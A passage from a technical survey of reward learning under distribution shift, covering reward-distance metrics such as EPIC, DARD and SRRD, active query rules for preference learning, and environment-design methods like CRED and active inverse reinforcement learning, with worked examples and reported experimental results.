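In both mazes, the distances clearly separate the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, but they are no guide to finer differences. In the test maze, the first three rows rank in the reverse of the order their distances predict, with the true reward third. Errors in policy training probably explain this, since no reward can be better than the true one.

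The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. Testing only those policies would not have revealed that both rewards are useless for training a new one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines such failures in rewards learned from preferences. It reports that their severity can depend on the reward model's design and the mix of trajectories in its training data, and it recommends testing learned rewards by training new policies from scratch.

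The last row shows why coverage matters. Gleave and colleagues designed the "Mirage" reward to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions seldom lead there and expert actions almost never do, so the distance is tiny under both. A mixture that switches between random and expert actions reaches the spot often enough to expose the error.

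### Transitions that cannot occur

EPIC removes shaping by pairing states at random, and many of the resulting transitions are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has no training data for such transitions, so its values there are arbitrary but still affect the distance.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to predict which states can follow. It replaces each reward with

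R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ one that can follow s′. The remaining stages are the same as in EPIC. Transitions from S′ to S″ may still be impossible, but they are usually close to possible ones.

Wulfe and colleagues first tested a reward that was correct for every possible transition, apart from harmless shaping, and random for impossible ones. In the bouncing-balls task, its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. In a second task, where a robot arm reaches for a target, they compared a reward learned by regression with one learned from preferences. Policies trained on the regression reward earned 82.3, about as much as with the true reward, while those trained on the preference reward earned only 32.8. EPIC wrongly placed the preference reward closer to the true reward, at a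 distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for regression. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preferences are too close to show how much worse the preference reward was.

DARD is itself sensitive to coverage. When the transitions came from an expert instead of random actions, the distance for the regression reward rose from 0.050 to 0.184. The rewards kept the same order, so DARD can rank rewards within one coverage distribution, but the meaning of a value such as 0.1 depends on the distribution. DARD also did poorly on PointMaze, where it gave a regression reward a distance of 0.195, compared with 0.015 under EPIC. Neighbouring transitions there have almost the same reward, so small errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

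For transfer, the choice between EPIC and DARD depends on what changes in the target. DARD assumes that the rules of the environment stay roughly the same. If steps that were impossible in the source become possible in the target, the learned reward's values for them matter, and EPIC takes them into account. DARD can also miss errors if its transition model is faulty. For example, if the model never predicts collisions and the test data contain none, two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions may look identical.

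Skalse and colleagues object to both distances. EPIC's bound depends on the size of the true reward, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. A regret that is small relative to the reward's size may then be most of the possible loss. Their STARC distances also use the environment's rules, which can be the target environment's, and bound regret from above and below as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' earnings. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance.

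### When most transitions are missing

All these distances need data, and sampled data usually cover few of the transitions that the formulas require. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid with 100 squares. The grid has at least 10,000 transitions if every square can lead to every other, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400.

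The usual estimate of EPIC adds up the rewards in the sample and divides by the number of transitions a full sample would contain, so missing transitions count as zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect on one transition in an example with eight states. They gave it a fixed reward plus random shaping, and EPIC's first stage should remove the shaping completely. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the resulting reward was 0 with full data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

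The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further averages over states that follow one another in the sample, chosen so that the shaping still cancels. The paper that introduced SRRD proves that its upper limit on the leftover shaping, relative to the size of the reward, is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that nearly all the missing transitions are ones that do not follow the environment's normal course. On a 20 × 20 grid where the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the sample covered less than 10% of all transitions. EPIC was then hardly better than a plain correlation with no correction for shaping, while SRRD came much closer to the correct distance of zero.

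Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, in seven domains with four kinds of reward each. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 cases. But identifying an agent is a different task from predicting regret, so these results don't show whether SRRD would predict regret better than the other distances in a new domain.

### Which source score predicts the target

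An experimenter who has scores only from the source needs to know which one best predicts results in the target. Wilde and colleagues tested this in their driving task, where an autonomous car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle. They drew 40 random weight vectors to serve as users and generated 200 estimates of each. For every estimate, they computed the weight error and the path error in the original scene, then the path error in five new scenes where the other vehicle started in a different state.

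| Task | Correlation of source path error with target path error | Correlation of weight error with target path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driving, with added features | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Navigation with local features | none | none |

In the four-feature task, the source path error accounts for 85% of the variance in the target path error (0.92²), and the weight error for only 8%, because many different weights lead to the same path. When Wilde and colleagues sampled 3,000 random weight vectors, the weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors clustered around a few values. The weight error counts mistakes in every direction equally, including those that don't change the path, while the path error counts only mistakes that change what the car does. A car that makes the right trade-off between speed and distance in one scene will usually make it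 in a similar one.

With more features, more wrong estimates of the weights can still produce a good path in one scene, which would explain the drop from 0.92 to 0.80.

The navigation task with areas marked as desirable or undesirable has 19 weights, one for each of the 18 areas and one for travel time. The new cases had different start and goal points. A route past three areas can be perfect even if the weights for the other fifteen are wrong, and the next route may depend on those weights. The path error in the source therefore doesn't measure errors in them. The weight error includes them, but it combines all 19 weights, and only a few affect any given route.

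The driving result has limits too. The new scenes differed only in the other vehicle, a much milder change than losing access to state A. The estimates also did not come from a learner. If many were poor, the wide range of errors would raise the correlation, and source path error might be less predictive among the small errors left after a few dozen questions.

In the driving task, the car took the best path in every scene when the weight error was below 0.01 (a cosine of at least 0.98), so errors that small seemed safe. That threshold may not hold in other tasks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora later sorted most of the scores that roboticists use into two classes and showed, with a worst-case analysis and several examples, that both classes can fail to indicate how good the learned behaviour is.

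## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so most learners in these benchmarks choose which ones to ask. A query rule scores each candidate pair of trajectories, and the learner asks about the pair with the highest score. To compute the scores, the learner draws a set of weight vectors from its posterior, say 100, and predicts how a person with each of those weight vectors would answer. The four rules below are all *greedy*, meaning that they score a pair only by the effect of the next answer, because planning a whole series of questions takes too much computation.

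### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues used *volume removal* in 2017. It favours questions whose answer is expected to rule out as much of the posterior as possible. Write p̄ for the probability that the person picks trajectory A, averaged over the sampled weights. Suppose the learner multiplies the probability of each sample by the chance of the answer, but does not rescale. The total then falls from 1 to p̄ if the answer is A, and to 1 − p̄ if it is B. The expected fall is

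p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄),

which is largest, at 0.5, when p̄ = 1/2.

Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that two copies of the same trajectory reach this maximum. The person picks either copy with probability 1/2 whatever the weights are, so the answer halves every sample's probability, and rescaling restores the original values. In the earlier delivery example, the weight on grass was either −2 or 0, and a customer with β = 1 would pick the detour with probability 69% or 23%, respectively. The average is 46%, so volume removal gives this useful question a value of 0.497, slightly less than the 0.5 it gives to a choice between two copies of route A.

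The rule still worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search for the best question, which tends to stop at a local optimum and so misses the useless question. But the search can find questions whose two options are nearly tied. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second, might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

Letting people answer "about equal" only partly fixes the rule. With three possible answers, the expected fall is 1 minus the sum of their squared average probabilities. At the threshold δ = 1, the expected fall for two identical trajectories is 0.64, which is below the new maximum of 2/3. But it is still higher than the 0.5 for a decisive question, where half the samples are certain to pick A and the other half B.

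### Information gain

The information-gain rule picks the question whose answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights the most. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H, in bits. A choice with probabilities p and 1 − p has entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for an even choice and 0 for a certain one. The information gain of a question is

H(answer) − average over w of H(answer if the weights are w).

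The learner's uncertainty about the answer thus counts in favour of a question, and the person's own uncertainty counts against it. With M sampled weight vectors, the formula becomes

(1/M) Σ_q Σᵢ P(q | wᵢ) log₂[ M · P(q | wᵢ) / Σⱼ P(q | wⱼ) ],

where q runs over the possible answers, and i and j run over the samples.

For two identical routes, both entropies are 1 bit and the gain is 0. The question about the detour gains 0.16 bits if the customer's β is 1 and 0.70 bits if it is 3. A question with two possible answers gains at most 1 bit.

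The assumed model of the respondent affects how easy the chosen questions are for real people. In the choice formula, a larger difference in reward always makes the choice easier. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also give unreliable answers when two items have almost nothing in common. They add this effect to the response model and generate questions using a rule based on information gain.

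Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, using 100 simulated users, on four tasks: an artificial linear system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. With both rules, the questions came from 500,000 pairs of random trajectories. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks, as measured by cosine alignment, with or without the "about equal" option. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially the early ones. The researchers repeated the comparison in three of the tasks without a fixed list of pairs, and information gain did better again. Both rules are meant to narrow down the weights, which is what the score, the mean cosine over the posterior, measures, so it doesn't obviously favour either.

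People also found the information-gain questions easier to answer. Fifteen participants in the driving and tossing simulations and twelve with a real robot answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. In the two simulations, participants preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the information-gain questions.

Information gain is still the usual baseline. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends it to neural network reward models. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses information gain for robot arms that carry objects across a cluttered surface.

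### Maximum regret

Very different weights can lead to the same best path, and distinguishing between them doesn't improve the robot's behaviour. Wilde and colleagues therefore proposed choosing questions based on paths. The learner samples weight vectors and plans the best path for each. For two vectors wₐ and w_b, with best paths A and B, it computes how much the robot would lose by taking B if wₐ were right, and by taking A if w_b were right. It adds the two losses, multiplies the sum by the posterior probabilities of both vectors, and shows the person the pair of paths with the highest result.

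Wilde and colleagues measure the losses as ratios of costs. Ellis and colleagues write the same idea with differences in reward:

P(wₐ) P(w_b) [Rₐ(A) − Rₐ(B) + R_b(B) − R_b(A)].

For a linear reward, the expression in square brackets equals (wₐ − w_b)·(φ(A) − φ(B)). It is zero if both weight vectors lead to the same path, however far apart the weight vectors are.

Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with information gain over ten questions, repeating each experiment 200 times. In the driving task with four features, maximum regret had the lower path error between the second and eighth questions, but information gain had a slightly lower error at the end. Information gain found more accurate weights, but this didn't lead to clearly better driving.

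Maximum regret did better on the harder tasks. In the driving task with extra features, information gain made little progress after the sixth question. Its median path error after ten questions was about 5%, and a quarter of the runs were much worse. With maximum regret, three-quarters of the runs were very close to the best path after eight questions. In the navigation task with 19 features, nearly all of the maximum regret runs found the best path after five questions, although a few failures kept the mean error at about 5%. The median run with information gain took eight questions to find the best path. Weight error in that task was equally poor for both rules.

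The two learners differed in more than the query rule. In the driving tasks, information gain chose among 500,000 pairs of random paths, while maximum regret chose among 40,000 pairs of paths that were each the best for some weights. Wilde and colleagues found that giving information gain the better paths did not change the driving results. In the navigation task, random paths did so badly that Wilde and colleagues gave both rules the same planned paths. Maximum regret also assumed that the user made errors at a constant rate, while information gain used the choice formula in Bıyık and colleagues' code, and this might explain some of the difference in results.

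In these runs, the robot was scored in the same scene where it had learned, so there was no feature shift. Maximum regret had the lowest path error, which it is designed to reduce, but had no such lead on weight error.

### A rule for any score

Maximum regret requires a planner that can find the best path for any weights. Ellis and colleagues wanted a rule that needs no planner and works with any score f that compares two rewards. Ideally, the learner would choose the question that most improves the score of its learned reward against the true one. The true reward is unknown, but the learner's posterior describes which rewards are likely. Ellis and colleagues therefore draw two weight vectors, w and w′, from the posterior and treat w′ as the true weights. The best question is the one after which two such draws are expected to be most alike according to f.

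Computing this directly would require a new set of posterior samples for every candidate question and every possible answer. Bayes' rule makes that unnecessary. After an answer q, the new probability of w is its old probability times P(q | w)/P(q), and the same holds for w′. The product has P(q) twice in the denominator, and one of these cancels when the learner multiplies by the probability of getting that answer. With M samples from the current posterior, the value of a question is

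Σ_q [ (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(q | wᵢ) P(q | wⱼ) f(wᵢ, wⱼ) ] / [ (1/M) Σᵢ P(q | wᵢ) ].

The scores f(wᵢ, wⱼ) don't depend on the question, so the learner can compute them once and reuse them for all candidates.

The target affects the choice of question only through f. The candidate pairs come from the source, but the learner computes f on trajectories that represent the target, so it needs examples of target trajectories but no answers about them. Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f: the two-way log-likelihood, the softmax distance and the EPIC distance. They negated the two distances so that higher is better.

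Information gain is formally a special case, with f equal to the logarithm of the probability of w in the updated posterior. This f does not involve w′, so the average over w′ cancels the denominator and leaves the expected log-probability of w after the answer, which is minus the expected entropy. Maximising it therefore minimises the expected entropy, just as maximising information gain does. But this f doesn't compare two rewards and contains no trajectories, so the rule selects the same questions whatever the target is.

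### Four weight vectors

For example, suppose the true weights are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1), with equal probability, and the person never makes mistakes. The learner can ask about a pair of trajectories that differ only in the first feature or a pair that differ only in the second. The answer to either question reveals the sign of one weight and halves the number of possible vectors, so both questions gain 1 bit. A learner that chooses questions by information gain therefore has to pick between them at random.

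The second feature is constant in the target, so two weight vectors rank a target pair differently only if their first weights have opposite signs. Before any question is asked, two random draws from the posterior disagree half the time. A question about the first weight reduces the expected disagreement to 0, while a question about the second leaves it unchanged.

Ellis and colleagues' formula gives the same result. Let f be minus the disagreement between two vectors in the target. Suppose the learner asks about the second weight and the answer shows it is positive. Two of the four vectors fit that answer, which gives four of the 16 ordered pairs. In two of those four, the first weights have opposite signs and f = −1. The numerator is −2/16 and the denominator is 1/2, which gives −1/4. The opposite answer gives another −1/4, for a total of −1/2. For a question about the first weight, f is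 zero for every pair that fits the answer, so the total is 0.

The next table gives the expected disagreement in the target after one question. It includes a no-shift control in which the two features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, as in the source. The ranking rule is the general rule with this f, computed on either source or target trajectories.

| Query rule | Second feature constant in the target | No-shift control |
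|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ranking rule, computed on source trajectories | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ranking rule, computed on target trajectories | 0 | 1/4 |

Only the rule that uses target trajectories does better, and only under the shift. Its lead ends after two questions, when the learner has found both signs under every rule. With a different starting belief, information gain can do worse than choosing the question by coin flip. If the learner is 90% sure of the first sign, a question about it gains only 0.47 bits, so information gain picks the other question, which is useless in the target.

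Maximum regret has a different problem here. Suppose a planner in the source can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The rule then pairs two opposite weight vectors, such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the person compares the best trajectory for each. A person with one of the other two vectors would be indifferent and answer at random, so the answer provides only half a bit of information and reduces the expected disagreement in the target to 3/8. If the planner used target trajectories, the rule would choose a question about the first weight, but the person would have to compare trajectories from the target, which this kind of benchmark doesn't allow.

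The learner could also account for the target through its prior. If the prior fixed the second weight at zero, information gain would pick the right question. Merker and colleagues compared similar options for a different problem, in which a robot has already seen demonstrations that neglect some features. One learner kept its beliefs from the demonstrations but chose questions for what they would reveal about the neglected weights. Another used ordinary information gain with a corrected prior, which discarded what the demonstrations had suggested about those weights and held the weights of irrelevant features near zero. The corrected prior led to faster learning. Compared with ordinary information gain and an uncorrected prior, it raised the normalised reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. So a fair test of query rules has to give them all the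 same prior.

### Three transfer experiments

Ellis and colleagues tested their rule in three pairs of domains, always with information gain as the baseline. On the 15-feature testbed, they compared information gain with the log-likelihood and softmax versions of the rule over 50 sets of true weights. (The EPIC version does not work on bare feature vectors.) Both versions clearly outperformed information gain on both scores, and each was best on its own score.

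The second experiment used Assistive Gym, a simulator of robots that help people with physical tasks. A robot arm has to learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. In the scenario, a laboratory owns a Sawyer arm but needs a reward for a Jaco arm, so the comparisons show the Sawyer and the Jaco is the target. Ellis and colleagues drew 20 goal positions for the spoon and defined the reward as minus the distance from the end of the arm to the goal, which is not linear in the unknown position. Over 100 runs, all three versions of the rule beat information gain on all three scores.

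The third experiment used the Reddit comments, moving from r/askvet to r/askphilosophy, with 50 simulated tastes in writing. Each question compared two comments on the same post. The log-likelihood and softmax versions again beat information gain on both scores.

Surprisingly, the log-likelihood version in the Reddit experiment did better on the softmax distance than the version built to optimise it. It was not yet ahead after the first few questions. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the greedy approach, or that some scores are a better basis for choosing questions in some domains. The timing fits the first explanation. The softmax distance depends mostly on the trajectories with the highest rewards, so a learner that optimises it one step at a time may quickly rank those trajectories well but neglect other information that would help later. The log-likelihood counts all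 pairs, and a learner that orders every pair correctly also ranks the best trajectories correctly.

A greedy rule is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement from the best possible series of questions if the score has a form of diminishing returns, in which an answer never helps more when it comes later. Ellis and colleagues note that common query rules for reward learning lack this property, and they do not prove it for their own three scores. Bıyık and colleagues claimed a guarantee for information gain in 2019, but Ellis and colleagues say that none is known, citing a later paper that shares several authors with the 2019 one.

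### Knowledge of the target or a matching score?

Ellis and colleagues' rules differ from information gain in two ways. They use target trajectories, and they optimise the kind of score that the synthetic experiment measures. Either difference could explain why the rules did better than information gain, though Ellis and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence that information gain is a poor choice when the target differs from the source.

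In the synthetic testbed, the target trajectories can give little help in choosing comparisons. The shift barely changes the means and covariances and leaves the reward differences close to normally distributed, so no weight becomes less important. The log-likelihood version should therefore choose nearly the same comparisons with either set of trajectories.

The softmax version may be an exception if the true weight vector has a large enough norm that the top few trajectories dominate the score. For those trajectories, the sign of a shifted feature's weight matters more than its exact size, so a learner with target trajectories could ask fewer questions by not measuring the sizes precisely.

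Choosing questions by the error measure used in evaluation can help even without a shift. Suppose the learner's posterior is normal, with a variance of 1 for one weight and 0.01 for another, and it can ask a question that would halve either variance. Information gain depends on the proportional reduction in variance, so it rates both questions equally, at half a bit. If both features vary equally in the target, the expected squared error is proportional to the sum of the two variances, which is 1.01. Asking about the more uncertain weight reduces that sum to 0.51, while asking about the other reduces it only to 1.005, so a score based on expected squared error would favor the first question.

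Other studies have found this kind of benefit. The maximum-regret rule of Wilde and colleagues did best on path error when the scene stayed the same. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies learning from an expert's actions, proposes one query rule for learning the reward and another for producing a good policy. In small grid worlds, each rule matched or beat earlier methods at its own objective.

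The clearest evidence comes from outside preference learning. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) compared information gain about a model's parameters with information gain about its predictions on target inputs. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces both ideas to David MacKay's 1992 work on linear regression. In the four-vector example, the information gain about predictions would be 1 bit for the question about the first weight and 0 for the other question.

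Bickford Smith and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, with a budget of 300 labels. The prediction rule did better in a test where the pool of images available for labelling matched the target. Its lead was much larger in a test where the network only had to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits equally often. The researchers then computed the rule on images from the pool, so that it no longer used information about the target, and it still performed strongly in both tests. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing questions for their effect on predictions, rather than from information about which predictions the target would require.

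That result may not carry over to the 15-feature testbed. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that parameters and predictions are closely linked in a linear model, so learning about one usually means learning about the other. In a neural network, many changes to the parameters have no effect on the predictions that matter.

On the synthetic testbed, each version of Ellis and colleagues' rules beat information gain on the other version's score as well as its own. This suggests that the rules' advantage extends beyond the scores they were designed to optimise. But the two scores have a lot in common, since both are averages over the posterior, use target trajectories, and depend on the length of the learned weights as well as their direction. A neutral test would need a score that none of the rules optimises.

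Target knowledge had more room to help in the Reddit experiment, because the correlations between its overlapping readability scores could differ between pet advice and philosophy discussions. A rule with target trajectories could select comparisons to test the combinations of features that matter among philosophy comments. The two robot arms may differ in a similar way. But neither experiment has a no-shift control or a version of the rule without target trajectories, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations either.

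### Runs that would separate them

The synthetic testbed could easily settle the matter if it included a version of the general rule that uses the same score but computes it on source trajectories.

| Query rule | Matches the score | Uses target trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | no | no |
| Log-likelihood rule, computed on source trajectories | yes | no |
| Log-likelihood rule, computed on target trajectories | yes | yes |

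If all three rules are scored in the shifted target, the source version's improvement over information gain would measure the benefit of matching the score. The target version's improvement over the source version would measure the added benefit of knowing the target. The same three rules would work for the softmax distance, where knowing the target is more likely to matter.

The experimenter should then repeat the comparison in two other targets. The first is a control with no shift, where the source and target versions are the same rule apart from random sampling, so any difference between them shows how much noise to expect. If information gain trails by as much in the control as it did under the shift, the shift did not cause its deficit. The second target should have a shift that certainly changes which weights matter, for instance by holding ten features constant, as in the four-vector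 example. If the target version has no lead even there, the test is probably too insensitive to detect the value of target knowledge.

The experimenter should test every rule with the same 50 sets of true weights, the same candidate pairs and the same prior, so that the rules can be compared run by run. Besides the two scores of Ellis and colleagues, the results should include the share of target pairs ranked correctly and the regret. Neither depends on the length of the learned weights, and no rule in the comparison optimises either directly. Including a learner that asks random questions would show how much each rule gains from choosing its questions.

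Information gain, random questions and the source version don't use the target, so the experimenter can run each of them once and score the same learned weights in all three targets. Only the target version needs a separate run for each target. For the log-likelihood, that makes six runs for each set of true weights, or 300 in all, and none of them needs human answers.

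## Choosing the environments in which to ask

A query rule can only pick from the comparisons available in the source, so it cannot make up for a feature that barely varies there. Some researchers therefore let the learner change the source, for instance by asking about delivery routes through another district or an imaginary one.

In the earlier example, grass had a variance of 1 in the target but only 0.04 in the source, and the ratios of target to source variance for length and grass summed to 26. If the learner asks half its questions in a second district where both features have variance 1, the average variance of grass rises to 0.52 and the sum falls to 1/1 + 1/0.52 ≈ 2.9. The learner then needs about a ninth as many answers.

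Researchers first tried this with feedback other than preferences. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generated imaginary behaviour for simulated users to label as good, unsafe or neutral, then tested the learned reward from new starting states. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, proposed driving scenes to an engineer, who wrote a reward function that worked in them. They chose each scene for its information gain about a linear reward with six features. With a simulated engineer, their scenes led to lower regret in held-out scenes than random scenes or the most crowded ones.

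### How CRED builds a question

CRED, the method that Tung and colleagues published in 2026, applies the idea to comparisons. It consists of two searches, one inside the other. The inner search looks for a good question in a given environment:

1. Sample weight vectors from the posterior.
2. Keep a few that point in very different directions.
3. Plan the best trajectory for each.
4. Compute the information gain for every pair of these trajectories, and keep the best pair.

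If the posterior includes both a customer who hates grass and one who doesn't mind it, then in a district with grass the planner produces a detour for the first and a shortcut for the second. Asking which route is better distinguishes the two customers. In a district without grass, both may want the same route, and in that case there are no two routes to compare.

The outer search changes the environment and reruns the inner search. Each trial involves planning several trajectories, so trying every environment would take too long. CRED instead uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. It then tries the environment with the highest predicted information gain plus a bonus for uncertainty. After the search, the person sees the best pair from all the trials.

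The search sets the wind in the lunar-lander task, the positions of seven objects in the tabletop task, and the surfaces of the streets along the shortest route in the delivery task. Neither search uses the target. CRED is designed to learn all the weights well and relies on the linear reward to make them transfer.

### Recovering the weights

With ten simulated users, CRED's final correlations between true and learned rewards ranged from 0.906 for delivery to 0.998 for the lander. The correlation passed 0.95 within four questions for the lander and within ten for the tabletop. Learning took longest in the delivery task, at around 16 questions. One baseline planned with the posterior mean, added random deviations and stayed in a single environment. Its correlation levelled off at around 0.6, and it found few informative questions after the eighth.

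Tung and colleagues then removed CRED's search over environments, or replaced its planned trajectories with the baseline's. Either change slowed learning or lowered the final correlation in every task.

They also replaced the optimiser with random draws of the same number of environments. CRED did better than all three random versions, except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive with it. The researchers point out that these trajectories did not have to reach the customer, so their features varied more. Variety alone can therefore work well when a simulated respondent answers the questions.

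It was less successful with people. The 25 participants answered six questions per task for each method. In the delivery task, the median correlation was 0.78 with CRED, 0.57 with random trajectories in random environments, and 0.38 with the baseline that planned from average weights. In the tabletop task, the medians were 0.97, 0.75 and 0.51, but the difference between CRED and the random method was not statistically significant. Participants rated the ease of choosing at 6 out of 7 for CRED and 4.5 for the random method. Wandering routes don't make choosing harder for a simulated respondent, which compares only their rewards.

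Reddy and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding a term that favours realistic behaviour. Without it, the search could produce behaviour that users would not understand and that was unlikely to occur in the test environment. Weighting the term too heavily, however, kept the search from reaching unusual but informative cases.

All of these CRED results measure recovery of the reward, not transfer, because the experiments had no separate target.

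### Testing CRED in new environments

The evidence on transfer comes from an earlier version of the method. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) used separate training and test environments in two tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a 15 × 15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. GPT-4 designed four such maps, one for training and three for testing. In the second, training used an artificial network of 12 streets, and testing used a real street network within 500 metres of a central point. The features in this task were distance, travel time and changes in elevation.

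The main score, a form of normalised regret, is the percentage of true reward lost by planning with the learned weights in the test environment, averaged over the posterior. The table also gives the share of positions where the learned and true rewards lead to the same action.

| Method | Changes the environment | Reward lost, grid | Reward lost, streets | Same action, grid | Same action, streets |
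|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | no | 4.43% | 0.33% | 92% | 99% |
| Planning with average weights | no | 6.32% | 0.62% | 93% | 99% |
| Planning with average weights | yes | 4.77% | 3.49% | 92% | 97% |
| Planning with sampled weights | no | 4.54% | 1.72% | 92% | 98% |
| CRED | yes | 0.70% | 0.01% | 98% | 100% |

On the grid, CRED lost less than a sixth as much reward as the next-best method, and its lead over all the others was statistically significant. Changing the environment helped much less when the learner planned with average weights, and on the streets it made that learner perform worse. A new environment helps little if the two trajectories in it don't reflect different preferences.

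The street task is a weaker test because reaching the destination dominated the reward, so about 90% of actions matched even before the first question. The shift from the training network to the real one probably also made errors in the elevation weight less harmful, because the range of elevation changes fell from half the range of distances to about a fortieth of it.

The 2025 experiments did not include randomly varied environments. The 2026 experiments did, but had no separate target, so neither set shows whether the optimised environments lead to better transfer than random ones.

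### Random or designed environments

That comparison does exist for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) chose each new environment by expected regret, looking for the one where even the best policy for the learner's current beliefs would probably do badly. Each method received 50 demonstrations in environments from a set of 20, and the researchers tested the learned reward in ten others. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

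| Test task | One fixed environment | Random environments | Designed environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

Random variation helped in three of the four tasks. Designing the environments improved results further in two tasks, and in the other two the difference was within the margin of error.

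Several environments are of little use if the same part of the reward barely affects behaviour in any of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, one of which the expert likes. The expert's actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and almost none in the second. The expert therefore acts nearly at random in both, and a reversed reward, which penalises the good state, fits the demonstrations almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where an agent can choose to stay in the good state, an agent following the reversed reward tends to leave it. The first two environments would be enough to identify the reward with perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour, but not with a limited number of demonstrations.

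### How much an environment reveals

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a rule for choosing environments and bound the resulting regret. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a fixed set and watches an expert act there. The reward is linear, as in the preference benchmarks, and the expert makes random errors with a known sharpness β. The learner aims to keep regret low in every environment in the set.

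They describe each environment P by an information matrix. If nothing in the environment is random, it is

I_P = β · covariance of φ(ξ),

where ξ is a trajectory of the expert. A feature contributes to this matrix only if the expert's choices affect it and the expert does not always make the same choice. In a random environment, variation due to luck does not count.

Adding up the matrices for the demonstrations so far gives the total information, I_n. The *information gain* of an environment is then the largest value of

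vᵀ I_P v / vᵀ I_n v

over all directions v in the space of weights. (This is not the reduction in entropy used by the information-gain rule for questions, although the two are related.) The ratio is high if behaviour in P depends strongly on some combination of weights about which the learner has little information.

Suppose the demonstrations so far provide 50 units of information about the weight on length and 2 about the weight on grass. Another demonstration in the city would add 5 units for length and none for grass, so the city's gain is 5/50 = 0.1. A demonstration in the park would add 1 unit for length and 4 for grass, so the park's gain is 4/2 = 2, and the learner should go there. After k demonstrations in the park, its gain is 4/(2 + 4k), which is close to 1/k.

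The same ratio limits the regret. If e is the error in the learned weights, the regret in environment P is roughly ½ eᵀI_P e. With high probability, the demonstrations keep eᵀI_n e below a limit c that grows only logarithmically with their number, so the regret in P is at most about c times P's information gain. The earlier formula for feature shift, Tr(C_T I_S⁻¹)/n, has the same structure, since it divides how much errors matter in the target by how much information the source provides.

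The information matrices depend on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so Villin and colleagues use two phases. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the weights, then repeatedly picks the environment with the highest estimated information gain. They prove that after n rounds the worst regret in the set is of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. If the learner kept cycling, and only one environment in 100 had any grass, 99% of its demonstrations would come from environments without grass.

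For an environment outside the set, the limit has a second term, which measures how much behaviour there depends on weights that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations cannot reduce this term, so the only remedy is a better set of environments. For example, if every district in the set lacks grass, the regret in the park may never fall to zero.

### Five times fewer demonstrations

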